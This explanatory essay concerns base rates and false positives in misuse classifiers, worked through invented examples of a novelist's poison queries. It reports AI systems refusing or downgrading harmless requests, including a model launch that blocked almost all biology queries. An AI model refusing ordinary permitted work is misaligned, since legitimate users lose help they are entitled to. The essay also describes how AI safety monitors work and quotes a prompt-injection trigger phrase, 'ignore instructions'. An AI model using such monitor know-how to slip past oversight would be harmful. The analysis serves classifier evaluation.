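# False alarms on rare but legitimate interests: base rates in misuse classifiers

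## What misuse classifiers do and why the rarity of misuse matters

A misuse classifier automatically scores items, such as chat messages, social media posts, card payments or whole accounts, for likely abuse and flags those that score high enough. AI companies run these classifiers on what people ask their assistants, social networks run them on posts, and banks run them on transactions. Because nearly all of these items are harmless, a classifier can be right about 99% of the items it scores and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. These mistakes may fall disproportionately on users whose legitimate interests resemble misuse.

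Suppose a novelist writing a murder mystery set in the 1890s asks an AI assistant which poisons a pharmacist's apprentice could have got hold of, how soon the victim would fall ill, and whether a country doctor would have noticed anything. A classifier scores the message 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags it because the company has set the threshold at 0.7. (Both numbers are invented.) The score roughly reflects how closely the message resembles the examples of misuse that the developers used to build the classifier, so it doesn't establish that the novelist wants to poison anyone.

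What happens next depends on the company. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its model Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks also cover files, search results and the assistant's memory, so an uploaded draft chapter could trigger one. If the classifier flags a dual-use request in toxicology (one useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), the system falls back to a less capable model, Opus 5. The novelist sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 5, which stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the novelist switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again because the question about poison is still in the conversation. Anthropic allows everyday educational questions about biology on Opus 5.5, so a question about Victorian poisons might get through if the classifier treats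 it as one of those.

Other consequences are harsher. An assistant can refuse outright, and a company can act against the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict access to the model's most advanced biology or cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It calls such enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic also combines automated systems with human review.

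### Topic, style and intent

Three things in the novelist's message could have raised the score. The first is the topic, poison. The second is the style, such as slang, dialect, clipped commands, or odd spelling that looks like an attempt to get past a filter. The third is evidence of intent, such as the name of a living person or a series of requests that makes sense only as steps toward hurting someone. The novelist differs from a poisoner in intent, and topic and style are at best clues to that.

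A single message rarely shows intent. OpenAI built tests to resemble difficult real conversations about self-harm and violence, and it notes that typically no single message in them reveals harmful intent, though the wider conversation can. A stated purpose such as "this is for a book" doesn't prove intent either, since someone planning a poisoning could write the same thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about another of its models, says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Ordinary research also sometimes involves dangerous materials. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A single message about venom components would look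 much the same from a drug researcher as from someone planning harm.

Developers often begin with the topic. OpenAI's misuse monitor, for example, has two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity or about biological and chemical risks. If it is, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the assistant's response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. This second stage is much more discriminating than a topic filter, but it mainly grades the danger of the answer, and two people with opposite purposes can need the same answer.

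Anthropic relied on topic even more heavily when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it reasoned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Part of what it blocked was a safety margin, meaning content that is very likely harmless but that a developer blocks on purpose so that less of the harmful content gets through.

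Deliberate blocking of this kind makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic defines false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. Professional toxicology is inside the scope, so a flag that leaves a pharmacologist's drug project with the weaker model counts as a correct detection. Under a harm-based definition, the same flag is an error, because a false positive is any harmless item that the classifier flags, whether or not the developer meant to block items of that sort. The harm-based definition is better for asking how classifiers affect legitimate users.

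### Counting the errors

Every decision has one of four outcomes. The classifier can flag real misuse (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or leave it alone (a true negative). Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are misuse. These figures are invented too, but they're convenient:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
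|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all messages that are misuse, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. *Recall*, or the detection rate, is the share of misuse that the classifier flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The *alert rate* is the share of all messages that it flags: 1,089 out of 100,000, or about 1.1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are misuse: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

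So about 92% of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 98,991 of the 100,000 messages. Calling it "99% accurate" is true but nearly useless, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that get flagged, which is 1% here. It's easy to confuse with the share of flagged messages that are harmless, which is 92%. The novelist cares about the first number when typing the question, while a reviewer looking at the flagged message needs the second.

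The general formula for precision follows from the table. Among all messages, the share that are misuse and flagged is the base rate times recall. The share that are harmless and flagged is one minus the base rate, times the false-positive rate. Together these two make up all the flags, so:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the top line is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The second term in the bottom line is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, about eleven times as large. The result is 0.0009 / 0.01089, or 8.3%. The formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses it to work out how low the false-alarm rate would have to be for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

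The same rule can be written in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see how much a flag changes them. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Before the flag, the odds that a message is misuse are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag is 90 times as likely on misuse as on a harmless message (90% against 1%), so the odds rise to 90 to 999. The flag is good evidence by most standards, but the odds started so low that the message is still probably harmless.

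If the company lowers the threshold, the classifier catches more misuse but also flags more harmless messages. Axelsson gives the example of a clown detector that looks for large red noses. It will spot every clown, but it will also flag Rudolph the reindeer. At the extreme, a system that flags everything has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 100%.

Published figures often leave out part of what the formula needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a table showing that a monitor with the same two-stage design had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult examples. The table doesn't include a false-positive rate or a base rate, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the monitor's flags are correct.

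### The base-rate fallacy

Most people who hear that a misuse classifier is accurate conclude that its flags are probably right. This is the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a flag by the classifier's accuracy alone and ignoring how rare misuse is.

The best-known demonstration comes from medicine. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues questioned 60 people at four Harvard Medical School teaching hospitals, made up of 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians. They described a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%, and asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease if nothing is known about the person's symptoms.

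If 1,000 people take the test, one has the disease and tests positive (the question doesn't give the test's recall, so the usual solution assumes 100%). About 50 of the other 999 also test positive by mistake. Only one of the 51 people who test positive is sick, so the correct answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the participants answered correctly.

People learning to build classifiers do somewhat better on this problem. Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan, who retell the hospital experiment in *The Base-Rate Neglect Cognitive Bias in Data Science* in Communications of the ACM, gave the same problem to 98 students on data science and machine learning courses, with a detector of lion photos in place of the medical test. 39% answered correctly, though they chose from a list of answers, so some may have guessed. The most common wrong answer was 95%, which comes from subtracting the false-positive rate from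 100% and ignoring how rare lion photos are. The terminology is also confusing, because Mike and Hazzan call the 2% figure the "true positive rate", a name that Axelsson and many others use for recall.

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned in 1955 that designers and users of psychological tests paid too little attention to base rates. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, were the first to study this neglect under controlled conditions. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a short personality sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather unsociable young man with a taste for science fiction. More than 95% thought Tom W. was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although another group of participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The graduate students relied on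 how well the sketch fit a computer scientist, even though they didn't trust the kind of personality test behind it.

In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that a set of descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants used these proportions correctly when they had no description. When they had one, their average estimate that the person was an engineer was 50% in one group and 55% in the other. Even when a description was written to give no clue to the person's profession, participants ignored the proportions and answered fifty-fifty. A reviewer reading the novelist's flagged message is in a similar position, because the text is vivid and sounds like a poisoner's, and nothing reminds the reviewer how few poisoners there are.

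Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, proposed that people leave out base rates because they think them irrelevant to the case in front of them. In a journal article of the same title, Bar-Hillel (1980) described the fallacy as a tendency to ignore base rates in favor of information about the individual case, when one should combine the two. How general this tendency is remains open to argument. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, asked whether people neglect base rates in general or only when they picture the problem in certain ways. The answer may not matter much for misuse classifiers, because the arithmetic holds whether or not people neglect base rates.

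Bar-Hillel also collected examples from outside the laboratory, some of which closely resemble modern misuse classifiers. One is an employer giving lie detector tests to an entire workforce when only a few employees have done anything wrong. Another is preventive detention. Several legal and psychological writers of the 1970s had pointed out that because violence is rare, a person detained as potentially dangerous is more likely than not to be harmless.

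### Unusual interests

A false-positive rate of 1% is an average over all harmless messages. If the errors were spread evenly, each harmless message would have the same small chance of being flagged, and most users would hardly notice. The novelist's risk is probably higher than that, and she faces it again with every chapter that includes a poisoning.

The novelist has a benign niche interest, meaning a legitimate interest that few people have and whose words or topics resemble those of misuse. So do amateur toxicologists and people who pick locks for sport, keep venomous snakes, or look for security holes in software so that someone can fix them. Sometimes only the words are similar, as when chess players discuss how black can attack white.

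Each of these groups is small, and a developer might understandably not think of snake keepers. But there are many such interests, and together they form a "long tail" that makes up a sizeable share of what people do with a general-purpose assistant or a social network. A classifier can do very well on common requests, such as recipes and homework, and do badly on much of the tail without its average figures showing it.

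A classifier with low precision isn't necessarily a bad one, because the ten messages it missed in the table matter too. Missing spam does little harm, but if one of those messages helps someone build a biological weapon, the harm could outweigh the inconvenience to a very large number of novelists. A developer might reasonably accept 999 false alarms, or many more, to catch it. Meehl and Rosen advised users of psychological tests to weigh base rates together with costs and goals. For misuse classifiers, that means asking who gets flagged when misuse is rare, how often the flags are wrong, and how much harm each kind of error does.

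## How many flags are right when misuse is rare

Take an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a month, 1 in 10,000 of which is misuse. That makes 1,000 conversations the company wants to stop and 9,999,000 it doesn't. A classifier with a recall of 95% catches 950 of the 1,000. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags 49,995 harmless conversations, so only 950 of its 50,945 flags are right, a precision of 1.9%. A false-positive rate of 0.05%, ten times lower, leaves about 5,000 false flags and raises precision to 16%. (The numbers are invented.)

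Better recall barely changes this:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 70% | 700 | 49,995 | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 1,000 | 49,995 | 2.0% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 950 | 5,000 | 16.0% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16.7% |
| 0.005% | 95% | 950 | 500 | 65.5% |

Raising recall from 95% to 100% adds 50 correct flags, compared with about 50,000 wrong ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,500, slightly below the base rate. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong until the false-positive rate is about as low as the base rate.

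A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 190 in the first case. This ratio explains a result in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models on finding invented references in research papers. If 2% of references are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, because a flag only roughly doubles the odds that a reference is bad. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references, but fewer than 3% of their flags were right because they also flagged so many good ones.

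### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

Axelsson's 1999 analysis of break-in detectors considers a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write about 1 million audit records of user and program activity a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records come from an intruder. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about 66% of its flags are right. If it catches only 70% of the intruder records, 58% of its flags are still right.

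If every ten records count as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day alongside two real intrusions. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

Nobody had run experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people can tolerate, so the estimate was partly a guess. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) drew instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators lose trust in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Human reviewers of misuse flags may well react the same way. At five minutes each, 50,945 flags would take about 4,200 hours to review, and reviewers would spend more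 than 98% of that time on harmless conversations. A reviewer who has dismissed the last 50 flags may dismiss the real one too, and the classifier and reviewers together would then have lower recall than the classifier alone.

The article also compared the target with published tests of real detectors. The best had a false-alarm rate close to 1 in 100,000, but several others raised false alarms ten to a thousand times as often as the target allowed. Progress since then seems to have been slow. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, though a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000.

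The target false-positive rate depends on the base rate, so not every application needs 1 in 100,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a hypothetical defense against impersonators who use AI-generated voices and faces on calls. It stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate calls, the same rates as in the earlier table of 100,000 messages, so at a base rate of 0.1% its precision is again 8.3%. Precision rises to 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks and falls to 0.9% if only 0.01% are. A stronger defense that interrupts only 0.1% of legitimate calls reaches 47.4% precision at a base rate of 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten therefore improves precision almost exactly as much as a tenfold increase in the base rate.

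That equivalence suggests that checking only where misuse is more common would also improve precision. Ho and colleagues propose limiting some checks to high-value decisions, such as large transfers. They also warn that the false-positive rate may be higher on deliberately difficult harmless cases than on ordinary traffic, so one rate can't be substituted for the other in the formula.

### What an alert rate gives away

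Companies seldom publish the precision of their classifiers, but they sometimes publish how often the classifiers fire. That is enough for a rough check. A classifier can't correctly flag more misuse than exists, so the correct flags can't make up a larger share of all items than the base rate. Dividing by the alert rate gives a ceiling:

precision ≤ base rate / alert rate

Precision equals the base rate times recall, divided by the alert rate. Recall is never above 1, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the alert rate. In the example with 10 million conversations, the base rate is 0.01% and the alert rate is about 0.51%, so precision can't exceed 0.01 / 0.51, or just under 2%. The actual precision is 1.9%, since precision is close to this limit when recall is high.

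When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Suppose the true figure was close to 5%. If 1 in 10,000 sessions was misuse, then at most 1 in 500 flagged sessions was misuse. For half of the flagged sessions to be misuse, at least 1 in 40 of all sessions would have to be misuse. Outsiders don't know the base rate, but they can consider whether 1 in 40 is plausible.

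"Fewer than 5%" might mean 1%, which would make the ceiling five times higher. The base rate also has to use the same unit as the alert rate. If the alert rate is per session, the base rate has to be an estimate of the share of sessions that contain any misuse, even one bad message in a long session. A low ceiling is consistent with what Anthropic had said, which was that it was blocking harmless requests on purpose. It would be a problem for a company that published a high alert rate and also said that most of its flags were right.

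### Why ROC curves hide the problem

Developers often summarize a classifier's performance with a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Neither rate depends on how common misuse is, so the curve looks the same whether misuse makes up half of all conversations or 1 in 10,000.

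The plot's scale also makes low false-positive rates hard to tell apart by eye. On a plot 10 centimeters wide, a rate of 0.5% sits half a millimeter from the left edge and a rate of 0.05% sits a twentieth of a millimeter from it, although the first means 50,000 false flags a month and the second means 5,000.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so the base rate affects it. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, then on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative cases. At one threshold it caught 500 positives in both datasets, with 160 false positives in the first and 1,600 in the second. The ROC curve was the same for both, but precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

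They also retested several programs that search for a type of gene, using 111 real genes from a worm and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder came second on the ROC curve (0.772) but first on the precision-recall curve (0.106), so which program looked best depended on the curve used.

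Precision-recall curves can also mislead. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends them for rare events but warns that precision looks too good if the test set contains a larger share of attacks than real traffic does. If a developer tests a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the curve shows the precision it would have if half of all real prompts were harmful.

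Summarizing the precision-recall curve as a single number causes a different problem. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the area under this curve gives extra weight to mistakes among high-scoring items, which can favor groups with higher base rates. They reject the common belief that it is the better measure whenever one class is rare. In one simulation, where 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, choosing changes that increased this area improved the classifier for the first group but made it worse at ranking the second. On real datasets, the effect was clearer where the groups' base rates were far apart. People with a benign niche interest could easily be such a low-rate group, so a developer who selects models this way may neglect them.

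A ROC curve is still useful for comparing classifiers before anyone knows where they will run. A company deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know the classifier's precision and recall at the planned threshold, calculated for a realistic range of base rates.

### Checking twice

One remedy is to send everything the first classifier flags to a second one, as OpenAI's misuse monitor does, and act only if both agree. Suppose each wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, the second wrongly confirms 1% of the first one's false flags, so both wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless conversations, or about 1,000 of the 9,999,000. If the pair still catches 950 cases of misuse, precision is close to 50%.

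If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's errors, the combined false positive rate is 0.5%, so about 50,000 false flags remain and precision is back at 1.9%. The second check removes only half of the false flags, when the company might have expected it to remove 99% of them.

Repeated errors are likely because the only harmless conversations the second classifier checks are ones the first has already flagged as misuse. If the word "arsenic" set off the first classifier, it may well set off the second.

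One study of language model panels suggests how strong this effect can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each model's answer differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators on roughly a third of 1,000 items. If the errors had been independent, all nine models would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. Kohli estimates that the nine models together were worth about two independent votes, and that differences in item difficulty explain little of the shortfall.

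The average correlation between the errors of pairs of these models was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two classifiers with false-positive rates of 1% had errors correlated that strongly, the second would repeat about 40% of the first one's false positives. That is close to the pessimistic case above, though the correlation might be quite different for misuse classifiers.

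Using a better second model may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the same figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These figures don't carry over directly to misuse classifiers, because a classifier can be wrong about a harmless message in only one way, by flagging it. They still make it a poor default to assume that two models' errors are independent.

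A second check is more likely to correct the first if it uses different evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. Requiring both checks to flag a case also lowers recall. If each independently catches 95% of misuse, together they catch only about 90%.

### The case for accepting many false alarms

A precision of 1.9% sounds like a reason to switch the classifier off. Whether it is depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* be the probability that a particular conversation is misuse, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless one, and C_miss the cost of letting misuse through. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

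*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version that also allows for the costs of correct decisions. In one example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it could lose the whole amount by approving a fraud, while a wrong refusal only annoys a customer.

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, flagging a conversation is justified when the chance of misuse is above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. The classifier's flags are right 1.9% of the time, well above that threshold. It wrongly flags about 50,000 conversations but stops 950 cases of misuse, which together are as bad as 9.5 million false flags. The harm it prevents would equal the harm it causes if a miss were only 53 times as bad as a false flag.

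Harmless users benefit from the classifier too. With the same weights, 1,000 misses do as much harm as 10 million false flags, so a company without a classifier would do about as well by blocking every conversation as by blocking none. With the classifier, it can let through nearly 9.95 million conversations, of which only about 1 in 200,000 is misuse. Anthropic similarly said that its biology block on Fable 5 made the model available to users in other fields. If the realistic alternative is to withhold a model from everyone, a classifier whose flags are usually wrong can still leave most people better off.

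In evolutionary medicine, *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why panic, pain and vomiting so often occur when nothing is wrong. If running from a noise burns 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal does better to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100. An animal whose instincts are working properly will be wrong 99% of the time when it runs from noises right at that threshold.

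The rule applies to the probability that each individual conversation is misuse, which can be much lower than the average precision. Suppose the company starts with the better classifier, which makes 950 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, and then lowers the threshold, which catches 25 more cases but adds 45,000 false flags. Average precision is now 1.9%, but the change added 1,800 false flags for each extra catch. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, but not if it is 1,000 times as bad. The classifier as a whole does more good than harm in both cases, so a company that checks only that can set the threshold much too low.

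### Testing the argument

To apply the rule, a company needs the probability of misuse, which a classifier's score usually doesn't give. Developers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of misuse than real traffic. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes, assuming that misuse and harmless use each look the same as before. By that formula, a probability of 99% from a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations becomes about 1% when only 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful.

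The true base rate is often unknown. Axelsson called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, assumes that 8% of real queries are malicious, 800 times the rate in the example above. At 8%, the classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 94%. Part of the difference between the two base rates probably comes from how misuse is defined, since many more people send a nasty message than try to make a poison.

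This uncertainty matters less for weighing harms than for calculating precision. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false flag, the classifier still prevents more harm than it causes when misuse is as rare as 1 in 1 million, even though more than 5,000 flags are then wrong for every one that is right. Below about 1 in 1.9 million, it causes more harm than it prevents. The harm ratio is the weaker number, because nobody has measured the harm of letting one dangerous conversation through, and a high enough estimate can justify flagging almost anything.

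The base rate partly depends on the classifier, because a classifier can deter misuse. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) models a firm and the hackers who might attack it. In the model, a detector benefits the firm only if its recall is above a critical level, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. The benefit comes more from discouraging hackers than from detecting them. If half of the people who would misuse an assistant give up because they expect to be caught, precision in the example falls from 1.9% to about 0.9%, so precision can fall because a classifier is doing more good than before. But the model also implies that a detector with recall below the critical level deters no one and can leave the firm worse off than having no detector.

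The simple rule also assumes that a flag prevents the harm. Nesse says the rule requires a response that gives complete protection. But blocking one answer may only send a would-be poisoner to a library or another assistant. If a block prevents the harm only some of the time, the company should multiply the benefit by that fraction. In the example, flagging at 1.9% precision is worthwhile only if at least about 1 in 190 correct blocks prevents the harm. A classifier that blocks information found nowhere else could easily meet that threshold, while one that blocks facts found in any chemistry textbook might not.

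Ho and colleagues point out that a detector can recognize a fake caller's synthetic voice and still fail to stop the fraud, because the warning comes too late or the victim ignores it. They recommend comparing results with a group that has no defense, since some attacks fail even without one. In one real case, a person on a call with a Ferrari executive's impersonator stopped the fraud by asking a question that only the real executive could answer.

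The harm done by a false flag depends on how the company responds to it. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is a call back before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. Suppose giving a harmless user an answer from a weaker model does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful ban does 1,000, and a missed case of misuse does 10,000. Using the weaker model is then justified when the chance of misuse is above about 0.01%, but a ban is justified only above 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%. Flags with a precision of 1.9% would justify the weaker model but not a ban.

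All of this assumes that 50,000 false flags do the same harm however they are spread across users. If 5,000 novelists and amateur toxicologists got all of them, each would get an average of ten a month, and some would stop using the assistant.

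## Why errors gather on unusual but legitimate interests

False flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across users, because a classifier that wrongly flags one message about snake venom will probably flag the next for the same reason. Five mechanisms concentrate the errors on people with unusual interests, and several can affect the same person.

### Topic is weak evidence of intent

As an invented example, suppose plant poisons come up in 50% of misuse conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, and 1 conversation in a million is misuse. The topic is 500 times as common in misuse, so its appearance multiplies the odds of misuse by 500, but this only raises the chance from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2,000.

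A billion conversations would contain 1,000 cases of misuse, 500 of them about plant poisons. They would also contain about a million harmless conversations on the topic, from gardeners, crime novelists and worried dog owners. A company that flagged every conversation about plant poisons would catch half of all misuse with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate among harmless conversations about plant poisons would be 100%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were misuse, and half of that misuse were still about plant poisons, about 1 in 21 conversations on the topic would be misuse.

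A single word or phrase can be even weaker evidence. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for language models, reports false alarms on prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively or innocuously. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier, lists "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as terms that arson shares with fire investigation.

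### Too few harmless examples

A classifier learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless, and for a rare topic the harmless ones may be missing. Developers looking for misuse collect messages about venom as a weapon, but few think to collect messages from snake keepers. Suppose the training data includes 200 messages about venom, of which 190 are harmful. A classifier that flags any mention of venom is correct on 95% of them. But if only 1 in 2,000 venom messages is harmful in real use, nearly all of its venom flags are wrong.

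Such a rule is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection doesn't expose the problem, since those cows are on grass too.

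Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that defenses against prompt injection, which is the use of instructions planted in text to hijack a model, learn shortcuts. They added a single string common in attacks to harmless prompts, such as "sudo", which Linux users type to run a command as administrator. Refusals rose by up to 50%, while ordinary technical terms of similar length had no such effect. When they put two harmless exam questions into one prompt, one defended version of the model Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second, apparently because attacks in its training data tended to come late in the prompt. According to *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), phrases like "ignore instructions" are frequent in the attacks that developers use to train such defenses, while harmless text with similar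 words is scarce.

Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as pictures of different bird species taken from different angles. A learning algorithm may not do well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. The same distribution implies that about three quarters of the subpopulations supply no examples, although together they make up roughly 17% of the inputs the classifier receives in use.

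A single mislabeled example can also cause false alarms. Feldman shows that when the data has a long tail of rare cases, the most accurate learner has to memorize the labels of one-off examples, including some wrong labels, because it has no similar examples to check them against. If an annotator marks the only message about growing foxgloves as harmful, the classifier may flag foxglove growers in general. Labels near the boundary between harmful and harmless are often unreliable. *GLiGuard* reports that the benchmark's label was debatable for a notable portion of the classifier's apparent false positives.

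The theory doesn't predict whether errors on an unfamiliar hobby will be false flags or misses, though a message full of dangerous-sounding words probably resembles the harmful examples most. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings generalize to more typical datasets.

Average scores can hide errors that gather in one group of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The area under its ROC curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall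 score hid the classifier's worse performance on untreated patients, who most needed it. A radiologist found the pattern by reviewing the errors.

Developers of a misuse classifier may find such patterns harder to spot because their data has no label for "keeps snakes". *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in medical imaging, where important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each case.

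One remedy is to write the missing examples. HaloGuard's dataset pairs each kind of harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic and similar words but a different purpose. Nearly half of its 1.26 million training and test prompts are harmless but close to a harmful topic. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts, and the larger 3.5%. But someone has to think of an interest before writing a pair for it, and even HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories can't cover every hobby.

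### When being unusual looks suspicious

Some detectors don't need examples of misuse. Axelsson distinguishes policy detection, in which designers decide in advance what behavior is undesirable, from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect. An early aim of anomaly detection was to catch intruders using someone else's account. An intruder might log in at odd hours or open unfamiliar files, so a departure from the account owner's habits is reasonable evidence of an intrusion.

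If a company looks for accounts that differ most from the rest, an unusual hobby is itself grounds for suspicion. Suppose the company reviews the 5,000 most unusual of its 1 million accounts, and half of these belong to the 10,000 users with rare hobbies. The company then reviews 25% of the hobbyists and about 0.25% of everyone else, even if no hobbyist has done anything wrong.

*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) simulated two groups and varied their relative size. As one group became smaller, the detector gave its members higher outlier scores and flagged them more often. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) explains that mainstream behavior sets the standard for what is normal, so a detector risks flagging minorities far more often. Irrelevant variety may make this worse. In a study of face photographs, *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests that some groups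 looked anomalous partly because their members wore so many different styles of hat.

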